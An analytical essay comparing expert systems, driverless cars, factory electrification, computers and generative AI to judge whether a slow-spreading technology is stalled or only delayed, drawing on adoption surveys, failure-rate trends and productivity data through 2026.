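Concorde could do what its makers had promised in regular service, but many technologies that impress people in demonstrations cannot. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, programs that seemed to reason like human specialists, and in the 2010s engineers gave journalists rides in cars that steered themselves through traffic. Both technologies worked in demonstrations, then disappointed most of the people who had planned around them. Driverless cars have since become a taxi service, while most of the early expert systems fell out of use.

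### Why a good demonstration proves little

Suppose a task has n steps, a machine gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the whole task fail. If the errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at another, the machine completes the task with probability p<sup>n</sup>.

| Success at each step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
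|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A ten-step demonstration will probably succeed at any of these rates, but on a 100-step job the machine in the top row fails almost two-thirds of the time.

Errors are seldom fully independent. If a machine works perfectly except in fog, and one run in 100 takes place in fog, it completes 99 per cent of its runs, however many steps each run has. People can also catch mistakes. A checker who spots nine errors in ten raises the success rate at each step from 99 per cent to 99.9 per cent, which is why companies often keep a person on hand.

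Rare situations cause a different problem, because there are so many kinds of them. A car might find a mattress in the lane, or a police officer waving traffic through a red light. If there are 10,000 kinds of odd event, and a car meets each kind once in 10 million miles on average, it will meet an odd event about once every 1,000 miles. A car that can't handle any of them will still complete a 30-mile demonstration 97 per cent of the time. In a 100,000-mile test, it will meet about 100 odd events, nearly all of different kinds. If engineers then teach the car to handle all of those, they will have dealt with only about 1 per cent of the kinds, and the car will fail almost as often as before.

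### Rules taken from specialists

An expert system was a program that applied hand-written rules to the facts of a case and recommended a decision. A medical rule might be that if a patient has a certain infection and no allergy, the doctor should consider a certain antibiotic. MYCIN, the best-known research system, gave this kind of advice. According to Software Memories' *AI memories*, an analyst's recollections of the industry, most products could handle tens of rules and good ones hundreds, but only a few systems had thousands.

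The label "expert system" was about as loose as "nanotechnology" later became. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, asked whether a payroll program should count as one because it contains knowledge of accounting and taxes. In a 1985 market report, INPUT quoted a software manager who expected people to claim AI for anything with "a slick algorithm".

Governments and companies spent heavily. Japan began a ten-year programme to build computers for AI in 1982, and the American military's research agency spent about $1 billion on a programme that started in 1983. Its goals included a driverless vehicle and expert systems to assist pilots and commanders. In 1983 management consultants were recommending only small experiments, but by 1987 they were warning clients that they had limited time to gain an advantage over competitors. Forecasters predicted a $4 billion market.

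The industry's favourite example was XCON, which chose the parts for computers made by Digital Equipment Corporation. Customers could combine tens of thousands of components, and a missing cable could delay an installation. Digital had tried and failed to write a conventional program for the job, then asked John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University to build an expert system. XCON went into use in 1981. Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that it configured almost every Digital computer and saved the company $25 million a year. That was useful to the company but not transformative, since it equalled roughly a third of 1 per cent of Digital's 1986 sales of about $7.6 billion.

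Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)* reports that XCON had processed 80,000 orders by 1986 with 95 to 98 per cent accuracy. That means between 1,600 and 4,000 orders had mistakes. Digital could tolerate them because staff could correct a parts list before the computer reached the customer, or send the missing part later. A driverless car that made the wrong decision on 2 per cent of its journeys would be unusable.

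### The cost of extracting and updating rules

To build an expert system, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed a specialist, turned the answers into rules, ran the program on real cases and returned with the ones it got wrong. Specialists often can't state the rules they follow, so the engineer had to repeat this many times. The work was so slow that builders called it a bottleneck, and they couldn't reuse rules about one company's computers to diagnose another company's pumps.

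The rules also went out of date. Soloway et al. (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*, report that XCON had grown to 6,200 rules in seven years and that about half of them changed every year, or about 12 every working day. If each change took one person half a day, including testing, the updates alone would have occupied six people full time. A company saving $25 million a year can easily afford six salaries, but one saving $200,000 cannot.

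Each rule can also interfere with others. A set of 100 rules contains 4,950 pairs, while 6,200 rules contain more than 19 million. The rules in most pairs don't interact, but an engineer who changes a rule has to know which others it affects. Soloway et al. found that XCON still performed satisfactorily in 1987 but was getting harder to change, and Digital was rewriting it in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

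### What became of the early systems

Gill (1995), in *EARLY EXPERT-SYSTEMS*, traced the fate of commercial systems built in the early and mid-1980s. He used a telephone survey to collect detailed information on an important group of systems listed in a 1987 catalogue. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. If the rate of loss was constant, about a fifth of the remaining systems fell out of use each year.

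Gill found that many systems were short-lived mainly because users didn't accept them, their developers left, the company struggled to move from building them to maintaining them, or priorities changed. He classes these problems as managerial, not technical or economic. But the loss of developers and the difficult move to maintenance closely fit the upkeep problem at Digital. A program whose rules need constant revision depends on the people who wrote it, so their departure does more damage than it would to a program that can run unchanged for years.

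The survey has no comparison group. Companies also abandon ordinary software, so it is hard to judge how bad one-third is without knowing what share of other business programs from 1987 were still running in 1992. The catalogue may also have favoured systems that their makers were proud of, in which case the typical system did worse.

*A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or even seconds. But a survey of British organisations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that they used the technology very little, and often in routine roles. Both findings can be true, because people write articles about successful projects, while a survey of organisations also reaches those that never started one. The expert systems market turned out to be about a tenth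 of the predicted $4 billion.

Rule-based software survived where the rules were already written down or changed slowly. Banks use it to screen loan applications, insurers to price policies, and tax programs to work out what people owe. An auditor can trace a decision to the rule that produced it, which helps when a customer complains. Manufacturers still use programs like XCON to check that the options a customer picks will fit together. Software Memories notes that the core of an expert system is what people now call a "rules engine". Ordinary business software absorbed that part of the technology.

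Specialists couldn't put tasks such as recognising speech and reading images into rules, so engineers turned to programs that learn from examples, including neural networks, which most researchers had long neglected. More money or patience would probably not have made hand-written rules work for these tasks, because the method was the obstacle.

### Driverless by 2020

Between 2015 and 2018, executives of the leading companies gave dates for driverless cars, most of them around 2020.

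| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Elon Musk of Tesla, December 2015: complete autonomy in about two years | Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in 2025, in part of one city |
| Ford, August 2016: cars without steering wheels in taxi service by 2021 | Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture, Argo AI, in 2022 |
| Lyft's president, September 2016: most Lyft rides in driverless cars within five years | Lyft sold its driverless-car unit in 2021 |
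| General Motors, November 2017: a large taxi service in dense cities in 2019 | Its subsidiary Cruise began charging for driverless rides in 2022 and stopped in 2023 |
| Waymo, March 2018: enough new cars for about a million trips a day within a few years | About 500,000 trips a week in May 2026 |

Two accidents did much to weaken optimism about driverless cars. In March 2018 one of Uber's test cars killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona, and at the end of 2020 Uber traded its driverless unit to another company for shares. In October 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's permits. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion.

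### The service in 2026

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept going. In February 2023 it announced its first million miles with nobody at the wheel (Waymo, 2023). Its weekly rides grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, a pace that would bring them to a million by early 2026, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In May 2026 the number was 500,000, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). Weekly rides had been doubling about every five months, but the latest doubling took 13 months.

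Hong (2026) reports in *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion* that Waymo was operating in 15 American cities by the end of October. The Alphabet division that contains Waymo and some smaller businesses lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $372 million, so Waymo has not yet shown that it can cover its costs.

Waymo's cars also account for a tiny share of driving in America. They covered roughly 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that rate, they would cover 200 million miles a year, less than 0.01 per cent of the more than 3 trillion miles that Americans drive annually.

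The safety results are much better than the financial ones. Waymo reports that over 271.3 million driverless miles to June 2026, its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. It also reports 95 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about 3 instead of 58. Waymo did the calculation itself, but federal rules require it to report its crashes, and it publishes the data for others to check.

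Earlier results were similar. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) cites a comparison that found an 80 per cent lower rate of injury crashes over Waymo's first 7.1 million miles, so the advantage has lasted as the service spread to new cities. Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, injury claims were 92 per cent lower than for human drivers, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

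Deaths are harder to assess. American drivers are involved in a little over one road death per 100 million miles, so average drivers would have about three in the distance Waymo has covered, which is too few for a reliable comparison. The figures also leave out freeways.

### What changed in the cars

Early driverless cars depended heavily on rules that engineers wrote for each situation, so they shared some of the weaknesses of expert systems. Neural networks took over recognising pedestrians and vehicles in the early and mid-2010s, and later did more of the work of predicting what other drivers would do and choosing a path. Waymo's researchers reported in 2018 that a network trained to copy human drivers from 30 million examples still could not drive reliably, because good drivers seldom get into trouble and so the examples rarely showed how to get out of it. They added artificial examples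 of collisions and of cars drifting off course.

Companies also built simulators in which software could drive billions of miles, and the laser sensors that measure distance became much cheaper. It is hard to tell how much each change contributed because the companies keep most of the details private.

A large fleet helps with rare events because it drives enough miles to encounter them. In the earlier example of 10,000 kinds of odd event, a fleet driving 271 million miles would meet each kind about 27 times, whereas a 100,000-mile test would miss nearly all of them. A fix also reaches every car at once, while each human driver has to learn separately.

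Remote staff still help driverless cars. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports that Waymo's remote staff assisted stopped cars in California 161,824 times in the third quarter, or about once every 200 miles and about four times per 100 rides. Most of these stops were probably minor, but a service that needs help this often could not run without the staff.

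### What still keeps the cars in mapped areas

Waymo's cars take passengers only inside fixed boundaries. Before opening an area, the company records its lanes, kerbs, signs and traffic lights in a detailed map, which the car compares with what its sensors detect. The cars then drive with a specialist at the wheel, later carry only employees, and finally carry the public. In Dallas and Houston, Waymo accepted passengers from a waiting list in February 2026 and let anyone book in August. Extensions are getting large. *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes one that Waymo planned to complete within a week.

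Maps are least useful where the road has just changed, such as at roadworks. Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 because of problems in construction zones, and began gradually restoring them at the end of July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California barred the cars from its freeways until Waymo corrects the problem, and the company suspended freeway rides everywhere, according to Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*.

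Nobody was hurt in the construction zone, so the injury figures don't include the incident. A taxi service can have an excellent crash record even if its cars sometimes drive where they shouldn't. Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* cites a CNN analysis that found hundreds of incidents in which robotaxis allegedly made dangerous manoeuvres or struggled with obstacles that people handle instinctively. Waymo called the incidents largely isolated.

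Waymo's fleet is now big enough that even failures that are rare as a share of rides can happen regularly. Its cars pass through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo pauses freeway robotaxi routes after safety and software concerns*. Even if they handled 99.999 per cent of them correctly, they would get one wrong about every ten days.

Failures aren't independent here either. Every car runs much the same software, so many can fail at once in the same unfamiliar situation. When the power failed in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped at intersections with dark traffic lights and blocked other vehicles, including other Waymos. Landymore, in *Days After Mass Bricking Event, Waymo Fleet Shuts Down Again*, describes a video of at least five Waymos stuck at the same junction. Human drivers make more mistakes in total, but they seldom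 all make the same mistake at the same time.

Waymo often deals with such weaknesses by avoiding the conditions that expose them. In April 2026 one of its cars drove into a flooded stretch of road. The company recalled 3,791 vehicles and, while it worked on a permanent remedy, excluded more roads and conditions with a high risk of flooding. This is sensible for a taxi service, because a customer can take another taxi on a stormy day. It works less well for someone who has sold their car, and it does not produce the vehicle many people expected by 2020, one that could go anywhere a human driver could.

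### What an observer could have known in 2020

At the end of 2020, driverless cars looked much as expert systems had around 1990. Several promised dates had passed, some companies, such as Uber, were giving up, and the technology worked in a few favourable places. Enthusiasm among the remaining users of expert systems had not been a good guide to the technology's prospects. Expert Systems Strategies, a trade newsletter, reported in about 1990 that companies using expert systems had grown steadily more confident for three years, although most of their computing departments were still sceptical.

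The trend in the failure rate was more informative. California required companies to report how often a test driver had to take over. Waymo's cars went about 1,200 miles between takeovers in its first report, for 2015, about 11,000 in 2018 and about 30,000 in 2020. The distance doubled roughly every 13 months and kept growing after the publicity turned negative. In contrast, by 1987 each addition to XCON was making the next change harder, although the program still worked well.

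Developers of driverless cars could also reuse more of what they learned. A rule from one expert system seldom helped to build the next, whereas a recording of an awkward junction in one city could help train software for all the others. In October 2020 Waymo opened a taxi service to the public in the suburbs of Phoenix with nobody at the wheel. Those suburbs have wide streets and dry weather, so the service was weak evidence that the cars could handle San Francisco. But it was much better evidence than a demonstration, because it carried ordinary passengers every day and Waymo was responsible for whatever went wrong.

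None of this would have given a date for the arrival of driverless cars. The takeover figures were also easy to misread, because each company chose where to test and had some discretion over which takeovers to report. Cruise reported about 28,500 miles between takeovers in 2020, almost the same as Waymo, but General Motors gave up on Cruise's taxi service four years later. An investor who trusted the trend could have been right about driverless cars and still lost their investment by backing the wrong company.

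## Telling a stall from a delay: electricity, computers and neural networks

California's reporting rules let observers of driverless cars track a failure rate. For most overdue technologies, observers can only count users, and a low count is consistent with either a delay or a stall. The best-known delay is electric power in American factories. Manufacturers probably first drove machinery with electricity in 1883, but they did not get half of their mechanical power from electric motors until shortly before 1920, and the large gains in productivity came even later.

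Economists became interested in this history because of computers. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The economic historian Paul David took up the puzzle in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), which compared computers with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity. He argued that factories had once waited similarly long for electricity to raise their productivity.

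### From one large motor to many small ones

In a steam-powered factory, a single engine usually turned long steel shafts hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, explains that the shafts turned all day, even when few machines were in use. Owners had to arrange the machines in rows parallel to the shafts, and a breakdown could stop a room or the whole factory.

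The first factory owners to electrify mostly replaced the engine with a large motor and kept the shafts and belts. This was useful if the nearest water power was some distance away, but it didn't change how people worked. It couldn't save much money either, because fuel for power made up only about 0.5 to 3 per cent of the cost of a product. In the 1890s some factories gave each group of machines its own motor and a short shaft, which typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 per cent, but this still saved less than 1 per cent of the total cost.

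The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Without overhead shafts, owners could place machines in the order the work passed through them, and cranes could carry heavy pieces anywhere in the building. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised reports from manufacturers, who often found that electric driving raised output by 20 or 30 per cent with the same floor space, machinery and workers. These reports came from enthusiasts at technical meetings, so they probably describe the better cases.

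Even if engineers knew this in 1901, several obstacles slowed the spread. Each machine's motor had to handle that machine's peak load, so individual motors together needed five to seven times the capacity of one motor driving the whole group. Toolmakers still designed most machines for belts, and in 1904 several of the largest lathe manufacturers had adapted only 30 per cent of their range. Many small firms could not afford a generator and had to wait for electricity companies to reach them. Few owners would scrap equipment that worked, so the new layouts spread largely through new factories.

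*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David 2000) puts electricity's share of factories' mechanical power at well under 0.5 per cent at the end of the 1880s and 11 per cent in 1904. The table gives Devine's figures for later years, with productivity rescaled so that 1899 equals 100.

| | 1899 | 1909 | 1919 | 1929 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric share of power for machinery | under 5% | 25% | 53% | 78% |
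| Output per hour worked | 100 | 114 | 128 | 220 |
| Output per unit of capital | 100 | 85 | 70 | 107 |

In 1919 electricity already drove more than half of factory machinery, yet each unit of capital produced 30 per cent less than it had twenty years before. Over the next ten years, output per hour rose by 72 per cent. *Historical Reflections on the Future of the ICT Revolution* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that the combined productivity of labour and capital grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades, then by more than 5 per cent a year after 1919.

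David found that the surge was strongly associated with the switch to individual motors, but that doesn't prove that electricity caused all of it. Factories also mechanised materials handling in the 1920s, though this was possible partly because the shafts had gone.

### Spending first and measured gains later

Part of the wait may come from how statisticians measure productivity. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson argue in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2018) that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on new procedures and training, and that official statistics mostly leave out the value of the results.

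Suppose a company with 100 workers makes $10 million worth of goods a year. It buys computers, and for two years it takes 10 workers off production to redesign the work and train everyone else. Output drops to $9 million a year, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent, although those 10 workers are producing know-how that may be worth the missing $1 million. When they return to production, output rises to $11.5 million. Measured productivity jumps by 28 per cent, but the company makes only 15 per cent more than at the start, and part of that is a return on the earlier spending. Official figures therefore understate productivity growth at first and overstate it later. On a graph, the error dips and then rises, roughly like a J.

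Brynjolfsson and his two colleagues used share prices to estimate the hidden spending. If a company's market value rises by more than it has spent on measurable assets, they treat the difference as the value of unrecorded investment. With this adjustment, they found that American productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above it at the end of 2017. The adjustment adds only about 0.3 percentage points a year to growth over those 13 years.

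The method works only if investors value companies correctly. In a bubble, their excessive optimism about a technology would look like valuable hidden investment, so the method is least reliable when hype is greatest. A company that had wasted its money would also see a dip in productivity. David makes a similar point about whole economies, which can spend heavily on methods that people later abandon.

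Computers followed the electrical pattern only in part. American output per hour grew by 0.83 per cent a year from 1988 to 1996, compared with about 3.1 per cent from 1950 to 1972. David notes that companies often used personal computers as little more than terminals for the mainframes they already had, much as factory owners had attached an electric motor to the old shafts. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, and in 2005 Jovanovic and Rousseau thought that computers were finally showing up in the figures, but growth then slowed again. The wide use of computers was therefore clearly delayed rather than stalled, but it is doubtful whether the same is true of lasting faster growth.

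David thought his 1990 comparison showed that it was too early to be disappointed with computers, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow.

### How long adoption takes

*An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries and found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies in 139 countries and finds an average of 41 years. Both find that the wait has become shorter for newer technologies.

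These averages include poor countries, so the country that invents a technology usually waits much less. They also measure when a technology arrives, which may be long before most people use it. *If Technology Has Arrived* (Comin and Mestieri, 2018) reports that poor countries have been catching up with rich ones in how soon they adopt technologies, but falling further behind in how much they use them.

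The wait hasn't shortened for every technology. Jovanovic and Rousseau found that information technology spread through American industry more slowly than electricity had, although its price fell far faster, possibly because a company gains by waiting if it expects a much cheaper computer next year. David, by contrast, found nearly the same rate of growth for both technologies. The share of factory power from motors driving machinery on the shop floor grew by 26.2 per cent a year from 1899 to 1914, and computers' share of the services that businesses got from their equipment grew by 26.4 per cent a year from 1979 to 1997. His figures for computers adjust for improvements in quality, which makes their spread look faster.

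A more serious problem for forecasters is that researchers can measure these lags only for technologies that spread widely enough to leave records in many countries. The averages therefore show how long successful technologies took, but forecasters can't use them to estimate the chance that a technology with few users after 20 years will ever succeed.

### Why early figures cannot settle the matter

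Forecasters often describe adoption with a logistic curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

N = K ÷ (1 + e<sup>−r(t−m)</sup>)

N is the share of people or firms using the technology in year t, and K is the ceiling on that share. The midpoint m is the year in which adoption reaches half the ceiling, and r sets how fast adoption grows. The table compares a niche technology that levels off at 10 per cent and has its midpoint in year 10 with one that eventually reaches 80 per cent and has its midpoint in year 14.2. Both have r = 0.5 a year.

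| Year | Ceiling of 10% | Ceiling of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| 7 | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| 10 | 5% | 9% |
| 15 | 9% | 48% |
| 20 | 10% | 76% |

The early figures match because, long before the midpoint, the formula is almost the same as

N ≈ K × e<sup>−rm</sup> × e<sup>rt</sup>

Early data can show the growth rate r and the value of K × e<sup>−rm</sup>, but not the ceiling K and the midpoint m separately. A ceiling eight times as high with a midpoint about four years later gives nearly the same early numbers. In year 7, a survey of 1,000 firms would find about 18 users with the lower ceiling and 21 with the higher one, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

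The difference between the two cases shows first in their growth rates. The growth rate equals r × (1 − N/K), so it falls as adoption (N) approaches the ceiling (K). By year 10 the niche technology is growing at about 25 per cent a year and the other at about 45 per cent. But this warning comes late, because by then the niche technology has reached half its final size.

Real technologies are less regular than this. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that the logistic curve no longer fits once the data include how much people use a technology, for example the number of telephone calls as well as telephones. Growth can also slow because of a recession or a lost subsidy and then resume, so a forecaster who fits a curve to the first few years will be too confident.

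### The return of neural networks

Neural networks are programs made of many simple connected units, which learn from examples by adjusting the strength of their connections. They attracted great excitement in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book about what the simplest networks could not do, and interest faded. Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a way to train networks with several layers. By the late 1990s banks were using networks to read handwritten cheques, but on most tasks other methods worked as well and were easier to use. In the early 2000s most researchers considered neural networks a dead end.

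In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton entered a network in the ImageNet contest, in which programs name the objects in photographs. The network's five best guesses missed the correct answer for 15.3 per cent of the pictures, compared with 26.2 per cent for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly all the leading entrants used neural networks.

The basic training method was still the one from 1986. Researchers had lacked enough examples and computing power, as well as some improvements in technique. ImageNet supplied 1.2 million labelled pictures, and the winners trained their network for about a week on two graphics chips designed for video games. Gamers had paid for the development of those chips, and internet users had uploaded the pictures. Someone who looked only at investment in neural networks would have missed both developments.

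Cheaper computing did not revive expert systems, because people still had to write their rules. A neglected technology therefore has a better chance if its main obstacle is the cost of something that other people are already making cheaper.

### Signs of a stall

When a forecast fails, a promoter can always cite the history of electricity and say that the technology is only delayed, and no sales figure can disprove this. David reports a related complaint about computers, made by the economists Alan Blinder and Richard Quandt in 1997. They wrote that even if computers raised productivity growth in the long run, the long run was an uncomfortably vague period for anyone managing an economy.

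A claim of delay is testable if it names what is missing and how to tell whether it is arriving. In 1904 the engineer F. B. Duncan said that electric driving would make no permanent advance until toolmakers completely redesigned their machines for motors. Anyone could have checked how many machines the toolmakers had redesigned. A claim like "the market isn't ready yet" can't be tested this way because it doesn't say what the market lacks.

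If a technology's use stays flat for several years while its price falls, that is a bad sign. Price was probably not the main obstacle, so further cuts are unlikely to help. Flat use is less informative when the price is rising. American nuclear power stopped growing as reactors became more expensive, so cheaper ones might still revive it.

Departing suppliers are another bad sign, but only if others don't take their place. Texas Instruments gave up on home computers in 1983, and several large companies abandoned driverless cars, while rivals in both industries carried on and found customers. The sign is worse when the remaining suppliers also shift their effort elsewhere, as Toyota has done by putting more of its hydrogen work into trucks and buses.

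The strongest sign of a stall is that nobody is building the complements. In 1909 electricity companies supplied the power for about 36 per cent of the electric motor capacity in American factories, and the factories generated the rest themselves. By 1919 the companies' share was 57 per cent, so an important complement, power bought from outside the factory, was spreading even though productivity figures were still poor. In contrast, the number of hydrogen filling stations in Europe has fallen.

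## Applying the checks to AI at the end of 2026

According to figures reported in December 2026, OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, but fewer than 10 per cent of adults use generative AI for work every day. Most current forecasts about AI concern generative AI, meaning programs that produce text, pictures or computer code on request. Promoters of AI will quote the first figure and sceptics the second, so readers need to know what each one counts.

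### Users, firms, hours and revenue

The number of weekly users comes from Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads* (2026). About 100 million weekly users, or 8.5 per cent, pay, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). The figure for use in daily work comes from a survey of nearly 70,000 adults by the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, with Google and the polling firm Ipsos. Nairametrics' *AI use at work remains below 10% despite global adoption surge* (2026) reports that 60 to 75 per cent of adults in most of the larger economies use generative AI at least occasionally.

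AI's share of working hours is lower still. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries. More than two-thirds used AI regularly, but average use was 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4 per cent of a 40-hour week.

Estimates of the share of firms using AI range from a quarter to nearly nine in ten. The best-known surveys ask different people and count different things (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). The consultancy McKinsey asks individuals about their organisations, many of which are very large. Ramp, a payments company, looks at what its own customers buy, and Inc. Russia reports Ramp's October figures. Goldman Sachs surveyed small-business owners who had been through its training programme (The Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). The US Census Bureau surveys American employers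 generally. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, by Census Bureau researchers, also weights firms by their number of employees.

| Source | What counts as using AI | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, October 2026 | Any business function in the past two weeks | 24% |
| Census Bureau, winter 2025–26, weighted by employees | The same | 32% |
| Ramp, October 2026 | A payment for an AI product that month | 57% |
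| Yotzov and colleagues, early 2026 | An executive reports active use | 69% |
| Goldman Sachs, August 2026 | A small-business owner reports use | 86% |
| McKinsey, mid-2026 | Regular use in at least one function | nearly 90% |

The Census figure is the best guide to how many firms use AI, and the weighted figure is a better guide to how many people work at such firms. Neither measures how much those firms use AI. Only 15 per cent of the businesses in the Goldman Sachs survey had fully integrated it into their core operations.

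Revenue is harder to inflate, at least when an auditor has checked it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its accounts in October before selling shares to the public. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives its annual revenue as $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025. American rules require an audit of the annual accounts in a share prospectus, but not of figures for part of a year. The larger figures for 2026, $16.3 billion in the first half and $17 billion in the third quarter, therefore deserve slightly less trust.

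OpenAI's figures deserve even less trust, because they reached the press through an investor presentation and company statements. The company reported revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter. It also claimed $50 billion of "annualised" revenue at the end of that quarter, a figure calculated by scaling up a recent short period to a full year. Nobody outside the company audits its number of weekly users.

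AI still does better on this check than nanotechnology did, because these revenues come from sales of the AI itself, not of whole products that contain it.

### A survey whose question changed twice

The Census Bureau's figures come from a survey sent to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. Until November 2025 the bureau asked whether a business used AI "in producing goods or services". The share that said yes rose from 3.7 per cent in September 2023 to 10 per cent two years later. The think tank EIG points out that this wording left out uses such as marketing materials and tax records. The bureau then asked about use in "any of its business functions", and the share immediately rose to about 17 per cent. By October 2026 it was 24 per cent. Around half of the 14-percentage-point rise since September 2025 therefore came from the change of question.

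The old series also produced a false alarm about a stall. In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the Census data in which AI use by large companies appeared to be falling, from about 14 per cent to 12 per cent. Willison (2026) redrew the chart a year later in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. Under the second question, AI use among companies with at least 250 employees rose from around 30 per cent in February to almost 41 per cent in October.

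The third wording dates from 19 October 2026, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* reports that in the first results, the share of firms answering "do not know" rose from 9.6 to 13.9 per cent, and the share answering "yes" fell from 24.6 to 24.2 per cent. But among firms that gave a definite answer, the share using AI rose from 27 to 28 per cent. The bureau hasn't explained the change, so the next few surveys will be hard to compare with earlier ones.

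Firms' own plans have been a fair guide to AI adoption, at worst a few months early. In the winter of 2025–26, their answers implied that 22 per cent would be using AI within six months. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), the share was no more than 20 per cent by May, but it passed 22 per cent by October.

### AI beside electricity, computers and the internet

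*AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) compares AI with three earlier technologies by counting years from the first usable product. For AI, it starts the count at GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in February 2019.

| | Electricity | Personal computer | Internet | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting year | 1896 | 1977 | 1995 | 2019 |
| Use at work six to eight years later | 10% of factory power | 25% of workers | 42% of workers | 45% of workers |
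| Years until about 40% used it at home | 26 | 22 | 5 | 5 to 6 |

Measured this way, AI has spread much faster than computers and at about the same pace as the internet. But the result depends heavily on the starting date, because hardly anyone used GPT-2 and ChatGPT appeared only in November 2022. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) counts from about then and concludes that AI reached in two years a level of adoption that took the internet about five. The figures in the last row are also not directly comparable, because the AI figures count adults and the others count households.

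A better reason for caution is that AI needed very few new complements to reach the public. People already had phones, computers and internet connections, much as the first buyers of battery cars already had electric sockets. They could also try AI for free, whereas a home computer in 1984 cost hundreds of dollars or more. Fast adoption shows that AI has got past the obstacle that stopped hydrogen cars, but it is weak evidence of how much people value AI.

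### Potential uses and actual uses

*Could Machine Learning Be a General Purpose Technology?* (Goldfarb, Taska and Teodoridis, 2023) used online job advertisements to compare emerging technologies. It looked for skills that employers in many industries wanted, including for research jobs, which are a sign of further invention. Machine learning and related data skills were the most likely candidate for a general-purpose technology. A job advertisement is closer to actual use than a patent citation, the measure on which nanotechnology scored well, because the employer intends to pay someone to do the work. But it doesn't show that the work succeeded, and the study's data came from before ChatGPT.

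Eloundou and colleagues instead asked which tasks language models could help with. They counted a task as exposed if a model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time it took without lowering quality. People and an AI model judged this from written descriptions of each job. By this measure, about 80 per cent of American workers could have at least a tenth of their tasks affected, and about 19 per cent could have at least half. These figures describe only potential use. Someone doing a similar exercise in 1900 might have found that electric motors could drive nearly every factory machine, but it took two more decades for motors to drive half of them.

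Appel and colleagues at Anthropic measured AI use by classifying a million conversations with Claude. In August 2025, computing and mathematical tasks made up 36 per cent of use, far more than the share of jobs in those fields. Education accounted for about 12 per cent and science for 7 per cent, and both shares were growing. One company's customers may not be typical of AI users, and Claude is especially popular with programmers.

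AI spending is more concentrated than AI conversations. In October 2026, software engineering accounted for 72 per cent of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a purpose. Customer support was second, and its share had grown from 0.8 per cent in June to 13.3 per cent. Kommersant's *ИИ играет по-крупному* (2026) reports OECD data showing that adoption was still low in construction, transport, hotels and restaurants in 2025.

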